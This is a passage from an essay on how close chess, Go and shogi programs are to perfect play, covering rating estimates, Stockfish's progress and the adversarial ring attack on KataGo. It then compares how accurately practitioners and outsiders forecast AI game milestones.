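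Schaeffer's team weakly solved checkers, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. They computed the result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and searched forward from the start of the game for replies that always led safely into that database. The forward search covered roughly 10¹⁴ of the game's approximately 5 × 10²⁰ positions, or one in five million. This was enough because proving that a player never loses takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. The project began in 1989 and stopped for about five years when the problem proved too hard for the computers of 1996. By 1996 the team's program, Chinook, was already much stronger than any human, but the proof took another eleven years.

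Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, showed that Othello is also a draw with perfect play, after searching about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ of its roughly 10²⁸ positions. Strong players of both games had already guessed that they were draws.

A weak solution guarantees that a program never loses, but not that it exploits every blunder. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) defines a solution that also gives the best reply to any mistake by the opponent, as long as the program has played perfectly. A strong solution of Connect Four takes 9,074 times as many positions as this kind.

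Two perfect programs can get different results against the same opponents. Nine men's morris, an old board game, is also a draw with perfect play. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) describes a program that ranks the game's drawn positions by how hard it is for the opponent to keep the draw. Its opponents nearly always made a mistake in one type of drawn position. A program that chose randomly among the drawing moves would never lose either, but it would presumably win less often. Perfect play therefore has no single rating, because the rating depends on which perfect program is playing and on its opponents.

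### What rating would perfect chess have?

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, has published several estimates. His method, which Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, set out, rates players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. A strong chess program analyses games between players of known rating and estimates how much each move lost compared with the best one, in units of a pawn. Stronger players lose less per move. Regan (2012), in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, fitted a line to this relation:

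rating = 3571 − 15,413 × average error

Regan fitted a line to the average errors of players rated between 2200 and 2700. The average error was 0.088 for a 2200 player and 0.057 for a 2700 player, and the line reaches zero error at a rating of 3571. But this estimate extrapolates about 870 points beyond the strongest players in the fit.

He supported it with a separate argument. If a 2800 player such as Kramnik could draw one game in fifty against a perfect opponent, he would score 1%. That corresponds to a gap of 798 points, which would put perfect play just under 3600. The weak point is the guess of one in fifty. If Kramnik could draw only one game in 500, the limit would rise to 4000.

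In *When Data Serves Turkey* (2016), Regan used 2.9 million positions from 48,416 games to relate players' ratings to their errors. The relation was almost perfectly straight, but it reached zero error at a rating of 3200 or less. This put perfect play below the two programs judging the moves, Komodo (rated 3337) and Stockfish (3354). Regan then corrected for the way people's measured errors grow when one side is ahead. Grandmasters rated 2600, for example, lost twice as much per move when they were three-quarters of a pawn ahead as when the game was level. With this correction, the line reached zero error near 3400. Both lines fitted the data extremely well, so the quality of the fit didn't help in choosing between them.

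One reader objected that the method measures the strength of the program used to judge the moves, since a player who always chose that program's top choice would show no error but would play only as well as the program. Regan agreed that his figure was for perfect play as judged by the program, though he noted that using stronger programs had generally lowered the estimate.

Regan's ratings of the programs themselves show that his method stops detecting improvement at the highest levels. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, he rated the winners of the world computer championship at 3065 for 2011, 2995 for 2013 and 2970 for 2015. The differences are within the margin of error, so the ratings show no clear improvement, although chess programs were improving quickly in those years. The method compared their moves with those of Rybka 3, a program from 2008, and it counts a better move than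 Rybka's as a mistake. In his University at Buffalo lecture notes, *CSE702 Fall 2025 Week 3 Monday* (2025), Regan warned that estimates above 3100 need evidence from other sources.

Regan makes a different argument in the same notes. He calls a player "top-class" if it would score at least 25% against any opponent. A 25% score corresponds to a rating gap of 191 points, so if Stockfish 17 is top-class, perfect play is at most about 200 points above it. He put perfect play between 3500 and 4000. This argument is better than the straight lines because it doesn't depend on human errors, but nobody has measured whether Stockfish would score 25%. It also requires the program to vary its moves a little, because an opponent who knew every reply in advance could steer the game towards a mistake.

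### Current rating lists

Some programs are now rated above 4000, but that does not mean they have passed Regan's limit. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) lists volunteer testers' ratings for two chess variants. Fischer Random shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, and Chess324 does the same but keeps the kings and rooks on their usual squares.

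| Program | Fischer Random | Chess324 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless 0.9.0 | 4101 | 3822 | 279 |
| Stockfish 18 | 4093 | 3829 | 264 |
| Berserk 14 | 4040 | 3764 | 276 |
| Dragon 3.3 | 3998 | 3734 | 264 |
| Renegade 1.3.0 | 3977 | 3708 | 269 |

The two lists agree to within about 15 points on the gaps between programs, but their ratings for each program differ by more than 260 points. Neither set of ratings measures how the programs would score against people. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a meaningful rating on the human scale has become virtually impossible because no human could win or draw often enough.

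The leading programs are also close in strength, with the top eight in Fischer Random within 33 points of each other. We would expect this near a ceiling, but we would also expect it if programmers were borrowing each other's ideas.

### How draws hide differences

When the best programs play long games from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw. If D is the share of games drawn, the stronger program can at best win all the others. Its largest possible lead is therefore

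400 × log10((2 − D) / D)

| Games drawn | Lead if the stronger program wins four of every five decisive games | Largest possible lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 108 points | 191 points |
| 90% | 21 points | 35 points |
| 98% | 4 points | 7 points |

A program could halve its rate of serious mistakes and gain almost nothing on such a scale if its opponents weren't good enough to exploit the mistakes.

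Testers get around this by starting from unbalanced openings. Stefan Pohl, who tests chess programs, collects positions from human games in which White has a clear advantage, though not a certain win. Two programs play each position twice, with colours reversed. The stronger one wins the pair if it wins with White and draws with Black. In *UHO 2022 Openings released*, one program's lead over another grew from 26 points with ordinary openings to more than 90 with unbalanced ones, while draws fell from 90% to about 57%. Pohl announced in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* that Stockfish's developers had adopted a set of these openings for testing changes to their program.

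The openings work because White's advantage is close to decisive. *COMPLETED* (2025) reports a 728-game tournament in which White won 303 games and Black won one. If the advantage is too large, both programs win with White and every pair of games ends 1–1. Pohl advises testers to choose less lopsided openings when draws fall below 45%.

*UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* describes a Stockfish user's match between two copies of the program, one of which could search twice as many positions per move. The copy with more search won 416 games, lost 122 and drew 462, a lead of 105 rating points. This can't be compared directly with the 77 points per doubling in the old chess rule, because unbalanced openings enlarge rating differences. But the match shows that extra search still matters when the positions are difficult enough.

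Checkers players had found a similar remedy. They considered the normal starting position boring, and their tournaments choose the first three moves at random.

### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

The Swedish rating list had Rybka at 2902 in 2006 and a program at 3558 by July 2020, according to AI Impacts. That is a rise of 47 points a year, close to the pace before Deep Blue, though part of it came from the list's switch to faster computers.

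Raw speed explains little of the progress since 1997. On the most powerful computers, Stockfish 18 searches more than 500 million positions a second, only two and a half times as many as Deep Blue. By the old rule, that is worth about 100 points. In a test that Regan cites, a program running on a smartphone in 2014 soundly beat one from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times as fast. By the same rule, a fiftyfold speed advantage is worth about 430 points, so ten years of better software added more than that.

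Two changes to how programs judge positions made a large difference. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, which had learned chess only by playing itself, had beaten Stockfish 8 with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. That score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points, though critics objected to the conditions Stockfish played under. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 70 million, so AlphaZero's neural network made up for a search that was almost a thousand times slower.

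The second change gave Stockfish a network fast enough for its own kind of search. The inputs of an efficiently updatable neural network record which pieces stand on which squares. A move changes only a few inputs, so the program can adjust the first layer's previous totals instead of recalculating them. The idea came from shogi programs. Stockfish 11, the last version without such a network, was already 150 Elo points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten. Doggers reported in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* that the network added about another 130 in 2020.

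Programmers had been refining Stockfish's hand-written evaluation for years, so the jump suggests that this method was nearing its own ceiling. They removed the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 16.1. Later networks learned from more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

| Release | Date | Gain | Game pairs won for each one lost |
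|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 12 | Sept 2020 | About 130 over version 11 | At least 10 |
| Stockfish 16 | June 2023 | Up to 50 over version 15 | Up to 12 |
| Stockfish 17 | Sept 2024 | Up to 46 over version 16 | Up to 4.5 |
| Stockfish 18 | Jan 2026 | Up to 46 over version 17 | 4 |
| Stockfish 19 | Sept 2026 | Up to 44 over version 18 | More than 3 |

The gains look remarkably steady, but that may be because of how the developers decide when to publish. In *SF18 finally coming*, a thread started by Uski (2026), Pohl said that, as he understood it, they wait until the program has gained 100 points of "normalised Elo", which takes account of how much results vary, so draws distort it less. If he is right, a slowdown would show up as longer gaps between releases. The last three gains took about 14, 17 and 7 months, which works out at 39, 33 and 73 points a year, with no sign of a slowdown.

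The falling ratio of pairs won to pairs lost might be a sign of a ceiling, but the developers may have changed their openings or time limits between releases. All these figures also come from matches between versions of the same program, which tend to exaggerate improvement. Other programs are also keeping up. Pohl (2026) found that Triumviratus 8.1 was only 11 points weaker than Stockfish 19 that November.

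In simple endgames, Stockfish has almost no room left to improve. Tables now give the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, including kings. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, shows that access to the six-piece tables added just 2.7 points to version 15's rating. Either the program already played those endings almost perfectly, or its games were usually decided before it reached them.

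### Claims that the top was near

Claims of a ceiling rarely come with a date, so we can't score them by log-ratio error. We can still compare each one with what happened next.

| Claim | Made | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regan: perfect play is rated below 3600 | Sept 2012 | Not refuted, but by 2025 he allowed up to 4000 |
| *When Data Serves Turkey*: about 3400, with "little headroom" | Nov 2016 | Stockfish gained about 280 points in its own tests by 2020 |
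| Regan: the ceiling "may be near at hand" | About 2017 | Too vague to refute, but gains have continued for nine years |
| Kappe: draws in paired games may soon end their usefulness | Sept 2022 | Had not happened by Sept 2026 |

The second claim was the least accurate. The 3400 estimate left Stockfish about 50 points to gain, but Stockfish gained several times that within four years. Those points come from games between programs, so a program may not have passed 3400 on the human scale. Even so, the claim was wrong about how much programs could still improve.

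Kappe noticed in *UHO Draw Death?* that the top ten programs were becoming so strong that even unbalanced openings often produced a 1–1 result. Two and a half years later, in a rating list from *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025), Stockfish 17.1 still led second-placed Torch by 54 points and drew only 48.5% of its games.

### How many stones from perfection?

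Before AlphaGo, Go professionals sometimes discussed what handicap they would need against a perfect player, and often said between two and four stones. These were remarks in conversation by people who had never faced an opponent much stronger than themselves.

Programs have since given top professionals two stones and won. In January 2018 Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, beat Ke Jie with that handicap. In December 2019 Lee Sedol played a farewell match against the South Korean program HanDol. He won the first game with a two-stone handicap, lost the second on even terms, and lost the third with two stones again. If we take these few games at face value, the best programs have already reached the low end of the professionals' range.

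Games between programs suggest that the programs improved quickly. Grace reports that AlphaGo Zero won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie, which amounts to a lead of 363 points. At 230 points per amateur grade, the figure DeepMind used in 2016, that is a gain of more than one and a half stones in five months. Self-play probably exaggerates the gain, but if perfect play was only two stones above the best humans, AlphaGo would have covered most of that distance by the end of 2017. The professionals may have underestimated how much better than them a player can be.

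Draws don't compress the ratings in Go. White gets extra points for moving second, usually 6½ or 7½ in an even game, and the half point makes draws almost impossible. Games are also longer, with each player making more than a hundred moves, and a small mistake can turn a win into a loss. Regan therefore expected Go to have a higher Elo ceiling than chess.

### Where the curves bend

In smaller games, researchers know how strong perfect play is and can track how close programs come to it. Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained AlphaZero-style programs with networks of many sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and compared them with perfect play.

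The curves had the same shape on every board. Programs with very little training played almost at random. After that, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 rating points, or 150 per doubling, until the programs approached perfect play and the curve levelled off. Each extra row and column multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by about seven. Jones could predict performance on larger boards from results on small ones. He also found that ten times more training could replace about fifteen times more search during play.

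Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros found a similar pattern in Connect Four and Pentago, another game of making rows. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), a program's strength grew as a power of the size of its network, provided that it had enough training. On the Elo scale, where strength is the odds of winning, this relation becomes

rating = 400 × α × log10(network size) + constant

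where α is the power. Every doubling of the network therefore adds the same number of points.

These results show that a trend can mislead forecasters about where the ceiling is. In Hex, the trend line stayed fairly straight until programs were close to perfect, so a forecaster who saw only the straight part could not have told how much of it remained. In chess, a forecaster could make the opposite mistake and think the ceiling is closer than it is, because gains can shrink when more games are drawn, as they did in Heinz's experiments with deeper search.

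### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs

In November 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported that they had trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program. Their paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describes how their program practised against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how KataGo would respond to the moves it was considering. The new program won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to play at a superhuman level.

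Ordinary amateurs could beat the attacking program, but it beat KataGo by getting it to build a ring-shaped chain of stones and then slowly surrounding the chain from outside. KataGo evaluated the chain as safe until it was too late to save it. A human beginner might well have seen the danger. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help. The method also worked against other leading Go programs.

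KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which helped against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues then tested three defences: training on hand-made examples, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender each learned from the other, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three. Most of these attackers used another version of the ring.

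The Elo scale can't represent these results. A score of 97% should mean the attacker is about 600 points stronger than KataGo, but the attacker loses to amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo in a normal game. A rating summarises results against the opponents a program has played. KataGo's training games were mostly between copies of itself, which seldom built such rings or attacked them properly, so it had little opportunity to learn how dangerous they are.

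Perfect play has to work against every opponent, including one that plays badly except in the positions that decide the game. KataGo fails Regan's test for a top-class player because it scores less than 25% against at least one opponent. His argument therefore can't set a limit on how far KataGo is from perfect play. Stockfish may pass the test, but results against other strong chess programs are not enough to prove it.

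### How much room is left in chess?

Nearly everyone believes that perfect chess is a draw, though nobody has proved it. If that is right, a perfect player would never lose to Stockfish and would win only when Stockfish made a losing mistake. Suppose this happened in a share e of their games. The perfect player's lead would be

400 × log10((1 + e) / (1 − e))

which is 17 points if e is 5%, 70 points if it is 20%, and 191 points, Regan's limit, if it is 50%.

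We can't determine e from games between today's programs. If Stockfish makes a losing mistake and its opponent doesn't exploit it, the game is drawn and the ratings don't reflect the mistake. The successes of newer versions in unbalanced openings show that older ones still made mistakes in difficult positions, but not how often a perfect opponent could force such a position from the normal starting position.

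From the normal starting position, the best chess programs are probably within 200 points of perfect play, and they could be within 20. In Go, by the professionals' estimates, perfect play would be up to about two stones stronger than today's programs. Those estimates were guesses, though, and the attacks on KataGo show that a program strong enough to give top professionals a handicap can still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness.

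## Were insiders better forecasters than outsiders?

By 2017 there were enough chess and Go forecasts to compare the people who made them. The table pools 31 of them, each from a named person, team or market. They cover every level of play for which someone gave a date, from beating David Levy to beating Kasparov or Lee Sedol. Where a forecast has only a minimum or maximum error, the table uses that figure. The typical miss is the median size of the log-ratio error, whether the forecast was early or late.

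| Group | Method | Cases | Median error | Range | Typical miss | Early / late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practitioners | Judgement | 11 | 0.0 | −2.0 to +2.4 | 1.5 | 5 / 5 |
| Practitioners | Extrapolation | 3 | −0.4 | −1.7 to −0.2 | 0.4 | 3 / 0 |
| Practitioners | Bet | 1 | −1.1 | – | 1.1 | 1 / 0 |
| **Practitioners** | **All** | **15** | **−0.4** | **−2.0 to +2.4** | **1.1** | **9 / 5** |
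| **Expert players** | **Judgement** | **3** | **+0.7** | **−0.5 to +3.8** | **0.7** | **1 / 2** |
| Outsiders | Judgement | 8 | +0.9 | −2.1 to +2.7 | 1.6 | 3 / 5 |
| Outsiders | Extrapolation | 3 | +2.1 | +0.2 to +2.6 | 2.1 | 0 / 3 |
| Outsiders | Bet | 1 | −2.0 | – | 2.0 | 1 / 0 |
| Outsiders | Market | 1 | At most +0.3 | – | 0.3 | Unclear |
| **Outsiders** | **All** | **13** | **+0.4** | **−2.1 to +2.7** | **1.8** | **4 / 8** |

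Some of the labels are debatable. Simon and Newell count as insiders because they were working on a chess program, and McCarthy because he had done research on computer chess. Papert counts as an outsider because he studied AI but not game programs. The Usenet readers of 1993 also count as outsiders, except for Robert Hyatt. This comparison excludes the polls because their respondents included both groups.

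Practitioners did somewhat better than outsiders. Their typical miss of 1.1 means they were wrong about the wait by a factor of two, while outsiders were wrong by a factor of three and a half. For a randomly chosen practitioner and outsider, the practitioner's forecast is closer 62% of the time. But if the groups were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance in more than a quarter of samples of this size.

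Even that calculation is too generous, because it treats the forecasts as independent. Levy made three of them, and Hyatt and Robert Hearn made two each. Dropping just Hearn's intuitive guess of ten years would raise the outsiders' median error from +0.4 to +0.8.

The groups also faced different questions. All but two of the practitioners' forecasts were about chess, whereas five of the outsiders' thirteen were about Go, where forecasters of every kind tended to predict dates that were too late. Comparing people who answered the same question at the same time is fairer, but there are few such cases. On Usenet in 1993, four of the six outsiders came closer than Hyatt, the only practitioner. Before the Lee Sedol match, crowds of mostly anonymous forecasters gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning, while Jonathan Schaeffer, a practitioner, and most of the Go players in an online poll predicted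 that Lee would win.

### How the counting changes the answer

| Forecasts counted | Practitioners: median error | Practitioners: typical miss | Outsiders: median error | Outsiders: typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | −0.4 | 1.1 | +0.4 | 1.8 |
| With "never" included | −0.3 | 1.3 | +0.9 | 1.9 |
| Without famous or press quotations | −0.3 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 1.8 |
| With deadlines that held treated as best guesses | 0.0 | 1.5 | +0.4 | 1.8 |
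| Chess only | −0.4 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.6 |
| Chess only, scored against Kramnik's defeat in 2006 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| Go only | +1.1 | 1.3 | +2.1 | 2.1 |

The one practitioner who forecast "never" was Tony Marsland, in 1984, and he hedged. The one outsider was Paul Rubin, in 1993. Levy also forecast "never" in about 1973, when he was still an expert player and not yet a practitioner. Including his forecast raises the expert players' median from +0.7 to halfway between +0.7 and +3.8. David Cahlander forecast "never" too, but he isn't assigned to a group.

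Hubert Dreyfus gave no date or level of play, though he is popularly credited with predicting that computers would never beat the world champion. Matsubara's (2015) lecture on AI and games, in *人工知能は世の中をどう変えるか* ("How will AI change the world?"), lists him as having told researchers this. Adding this supposed forecast to Rubin's answer would move the outsiders' median error to +1.3, three times the original figure.

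Removing quotations favours the practitioners. It excludes forecasts by Simon and Newell, Berliner and Coulom among the practitioners, and by Jim Adams and Piet Hut among the outsiders. The practitioners' typical miss falls to 0.6, while the outsiders' stays the same. It also excludes Kasparov's "No way" and Levy's remark about International Masters, leaving Mike Valvo as the only expert player. The poor reputation of players as forecasters of chess programs therefore rests on quotable remarks by two men.

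Deadlines have the opposite effect. Four practitioners correctly said that something would happen "within" a certain time. The pool leaves these forecasts out because they give no best guess. If we treat the deadlines as best guesses, the practitioners' typical miss rises to 1.5. In Go, both groups then have a median error of +2.1, and the two practitioners' apparent advantage disappears.

The choice of chess milestone matters just as much. When forecasts are measured against Kramnik's defeat in 2006, practitioners and outsiders are equally far off and equally early. Most of the practitioners' advantage in chess therefore depends on when IBM built Deep Blue, which few of them could have known.

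### Shogi as a test

Shogi, or Japanese chess, lets players return captured pieces to the board as their own. Positions average about 80 legal moves, compared with 35 in chess, so programs took longer to master it. Takenobu Takizawa, in *Computer Shogi 2000 through 2004*, recalls that when his group wrote the first shogi program in November 1974, programs were predicted to need about 50 years to reach amateur 1 dan. By 1995 Hiroyuki Iida, a professional player and university researcher, judged the best programs to be a strong 1 dan. The wait was therefore at most 21 years, which gives an error of at least +1.3.

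Chess practitioners erred in the opposite direction, more often predicting milestones too early than too late. In 1974 the shogi programmers had no earlier programs to compare with their own. Takizawa credits much of the later progress to the Computer Shogi Association, which he and Yoshiyuki Kotani founded in 1986 and which began holding tournaments in 1990.

In the mid-1990s a Japanese shogi yearbook asked professionals when a computer would beat them. Yoshiharu Habu, the best player of his time, answered 2015. In May 2015 Matsubara, a shogi-program researcher, said that a computer playing at full strength could already win most of its games against Habu. *The History of the World Computer Shogi Championship (WCSC)*, a paper published that October, also described the top programs as equal in strength to the top human players. Habu's error was about zero when measured by playing strength.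 In 2017 the program Ponanza beat Amahiko Satō, who held the Meijin title, in both games of their match. Using that match instead gives an error of −0.1.

Habu had no obvious reason to welcome the result, yet he forecast it 19 years ahead, more accurately than almost anyone did in chess or Go. His answer is also the one that people repeat, so it tells us little about the other professionals. Some years after the survey, Takizawa described him as one of the few professionals who recognized how far the programs had come. Akira Watanabe, another leading player, narrowly beat the program Bonanza in 2007 and reportedly said the following year that he expected to keep beating programs for ten years. His forecast was too late by at least 0.5 if programs caught up in 2015, or by at least 0.2 if we date that to Satō's defeat.

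The date is uncertain because the players decided whether and how to play. In October 2005 the Japan Shogi Association barred professionals from playing computers without permission. In spring 2015 five professionals beat five programs three games to two, but Matsubara called it effectively a handicap match. Each program ran on a single computer, and the programmers had to freeze their programs months in advance and lend them to the professionals, who could study them for weaknesses.

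One program, Selene, lost by breaking the rules. Another, AWAKE, had a bug that an amateur had publicly exposed months earlier, but its author was not allowed to fix it. AWAKE's opponent steered the game into the position that triggered the bug. AWAKE's author resigned at once, partly in protest, though the game could have gone on for a long time.

Matsubara thought the best players might avoid a match until the programs had overtaken them. He mentioned Othello, in which the top human did not face a computer until 1997, when the machine won easily. Anyone forecasting that a champion will lose a match is therefore also forecasting that the champion will agree to play. Expert players should know more about that than programmers do, but they can also delay the match and make the sceptics among them look right.

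In the same lecture, Matsubara forecast that no human would be able to win in five or six years. Satō was defeated two years later, but his two losses do not show that no human could have won a game, so the forecast cannot be firmly scored. On Floodgate, a server where shogi programs play each other, the highest rating rose by about 600 points between May 2015 and May 2018. If that gain carried over to human opponents, a player who equaled the top program in 2015 would have scored about one point in 33 games against the top program in 2018, well before Matsubara's date.

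### What AI researchers expected in other games

In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when AI would be able to do various tasks. Few of the researchers built game-playing programs, and each saw only four tasks, chosen at random. Some estimated the number of years until AI had a 50% chance of success, while others estimated the probability of success within 10, 20 and 50 years. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the median answers for games.

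| Milestone | Years until an even chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 90% |
| Beat the best humans at new levels of Angry Birds | 4 | 90% | 95% |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players half the time, using only a video of the screen | 5 | 70% | 90% |
| Beat the best Go players after no more training games than they have played | 8.5 | 10% | 25% |
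| Outscore professional game testers on every Atari game | 10 | 50% | 60% |

The poker forecast did well. In July 2019, about three years after the survey, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook reported that their program Pluribus had beaten professionals at six-player poker, though it never entered the World Series. The date forecast for Atari was too late. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the usual human benchmark on all 57 games in March 2020, less than four years after the survey, for an error of about +1.4.

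The StarCraft result is less clear. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals in matches announced in January 2019 and reached the game's top league later that year, but that falls short of winning half its games against the very best players. The median forecast was 2020 for Angry Birds and about the end of 2024 for Go with limited training. Neither task led to a contest as famous as AlphaGo's, but the lack of a result does not refute either forecast, because the survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year of deciding to.

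The Go milestone is the most demanding of these. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, compared with perhaps 50,000 games in Lee Sedol's life. The wording of the question also affected forecasts most for this milestone. Researchers who named a year expected an even chance within 8.5 years. Those who gave probabilities put the chance at 25% after 20 years and 60% after 50. A straight line between those two points reaches 50% after about 41 years, nearly five times as long.

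On the log-ratio scale, that difference is 2.3, while the typical misses of practitioners and outsiders in chess and Go differ by only 0.7. Two surveys of the same experts could therefore differ more than surveys of experts and outsiders, because of the question format alone. AI Impacts found the same tendency in most of its questions: people gave later forecasts when they had to state a probability for a fixed date. The old chess and Go forecasts almost always answered the question "when?", which tends to produce earlier dates.

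### Brundage marks his own forecasts

In January 2017 Miles Brundage, who did not build game-playing programs, published predictions for the year with a probability for each, and he scored them twelve months later. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reports a Brier score of 0.22, slightly better than the 0.25 he would have got by always saying 50%. His formula includes one conditional forecast that he had said he would not count. Without it, the score is 0.21 on eleven forecasts.

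Three of the eleven forecasts extended a measured trend in Atari scores. Random play scores 0% and a professional game tester scores 100%, and researchers take the mean or median over about 50 games. Brundage gave an 80% chance that the best median score at the end of 2017 would be between 300% and 500%, and a 60% chance that it would be at least 400%. The system Ape-X reached 434%, so both forecasts were right, as was his range for the mean score. These three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.12, while the other eight average 0.25, no better than guessing 50% every time.

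The Atari trend, like the chess trend, held because people kept using bigger machines. Ape-X used far more computing power than earlier systems. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped Brundage judge the results, pointed out that none of the three predictions would have come true on equal computing power. Rainbow, the best system that used about as much computing power as those of 2016, had a median score of only 223%. Marking the three forecasts wrong for that reason raises their average Brier score from 0.12 to 0.45.

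Brundage's earlier extrapolation had a similar weakness. In May 2016 he predicted a median score of roughly 190% to 250% by the end of that year, and in January 2017 he judged the prediction about right. A year later he gave the 2016 record as about 150%, which was below his range, or about 250%, at the top of his range, for a system whose settings researchers had adjusted for each game.

All of Brundage's wrong forecasts were too optimistic, though a few set only a minimum level of progress and so could not have been too pessimistic. For speech recognition and the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, he thought he had relied too much on a few experts who expected rapid progress. He did better in areas he knew well, but the areas he knew best were also the ones with measured trends, so we can't tell from his results how much each advantage helped.

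### Experts on AI in general

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala compared predictions of human-level AI by experts and non-experts, using a collection assembled for the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found little difference between the two groups' predictions. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the comparison could not show which group was more accurate.

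The collection itself was narrow. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) later reported that about 70% of 65 forecasts gathered by contractors working with MIRI came from three sources. Five were from the earliest AI scientists, and 18 were from a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s and included a co-founder of MIRI. Another 23 came from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, many of them for a website that MIRI had created.

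Muehlhauser suspected that researchers with different contacts would have found different forecasts. If the experts and non-experts in a collection read the same mailing lists, their agreement is not surprising. Chess and Go forecasts have the advantage of known outcomes, but which forecasts survive similarly depends on chance.

Quotations about AI in general also change as people repeat them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Herbert Simon forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but he also discussed the jobs in which people would keep an advantage. Taking both quotations at face value makes the experts look more reckless than they were.

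### Knowledge, obstacles and stakes

One argument for trusting practitioners is that they know how good current programs are. Some people who answered the 1997 survey about Go seem to have overrated the programs, and outsiders could easily do worse. The practitioners' advantage in the pool is consistent with this argument. But this knowledge was not enough for Coulom, who had written one of the best Go programs and still expected a wait more than five times as long as the actual one.

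Close knowledge can also make an obstacle look bigger than it is. Hyatt made his forecast for chess at least ten years later, largely because his program mishandled isolated pawns. An outsider would not have known about the problem and might have stayed with the year 2000. Deep Thought's designers made the opposite mistake and allowed too little time to build their next machine. Expertise can push a forecast in either direction, depending on which part of the work the practitioner is thinking about.

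Having a stake in the outcome should affect forecasts more consistently. Programmers who need money and attention have a reason to promise early success, and players have a reason to hope that it never comes. Matsubara reported that when shogi professionals began to lose to computers, angry readers flooded the losers' blogs, and more people began to say that shogi had little to do with intelligence anyway. Even players who had known that they would lose one day found it hard to accept when it happened.

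The pooled forecasts fit this explanation only loosely. Nine of the practitioners' forecasts were early and five were late, but 14 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 42% of the time. Several individuals do not fit it at all. Habu had as much to lose as any player, yet his forecast was almost exactly right. Levy ran a chess-program business in 1989 but gave a date 17 years too late. Berliner's forecast was early, even though it was about a machine that his rivals were going to build.

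The insiders with the most useful knowledge often made no public forecasts. In 2015, nobody outside DeepMind knew how fast AlphaGo was improving. DeepMind's terms for the match revealed some of its confidence, but it had published no forecast. Companies have good reasons to keep such information private, so the public record tends to contain forecasts from insiders who knew less.

People who bet lose money if they are too optimistic, but bets can't show whether insiders or outsiders forecast better. The believer and the doubter are often both insiders, as when Darren Cook accepted John Tromp's bet on Go. Doubters usually won the bets described so far on whether a program would reach a certain level by a deadline, but short deadlines favor doubters.

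### Method or group?

The type of extrapolation mattered more than the forecaster's occupation in this sample. Two practitioners, Levy in 1986 and Hiroshi Yamashita in 2011, and an outsider, Ray Kurzweil in 1990, extended a line through the measured strength of programs, and all three had errors of 0.4 or less. The Deep Thought team, who were practitioners, and Hearn, an outsider, calculated how much stronger a program would become on faster hardware, and had errors of 1.7 and 2.1.

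Nick Bostrom is the exception. He started from the yearly improvement of Go programs and still had an error of +2.6, mostly because he overestimated the gap between the programs and the champion. So a forecaster who extends a trend also needs to know how far the programs have to go, and a practitioner or a strong player would be more likely to get that right.

Three of the four forecasts based on measured strength were within 0.5 of the truth, compared with seven of the 22 based on judgement. If the ten accurate forecasts were distributed at random among the 26, at least three would be among the four based on measured strength about 14% of the time. The cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary, and people who extrapolated to the wrong year had less reason to mention it afterwards. Brundage's results also favour measured strength, and they avoid this selective reporting because he published his forecasts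 in advance and assessed all of them. But three of his forecasts were about scores on the same set of Atari games.

Settling whether occupation matters would take far more data. If practitioners really beat outsiders 62% of the time, a study would need about 90 independent forecasts from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Forecasts of the same match are not independent, so the study would need them to cover dozens of separate milestones. It would also need a list of who was asked about each milestone before the result was known.

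## Why do plateau claims keep coming back?

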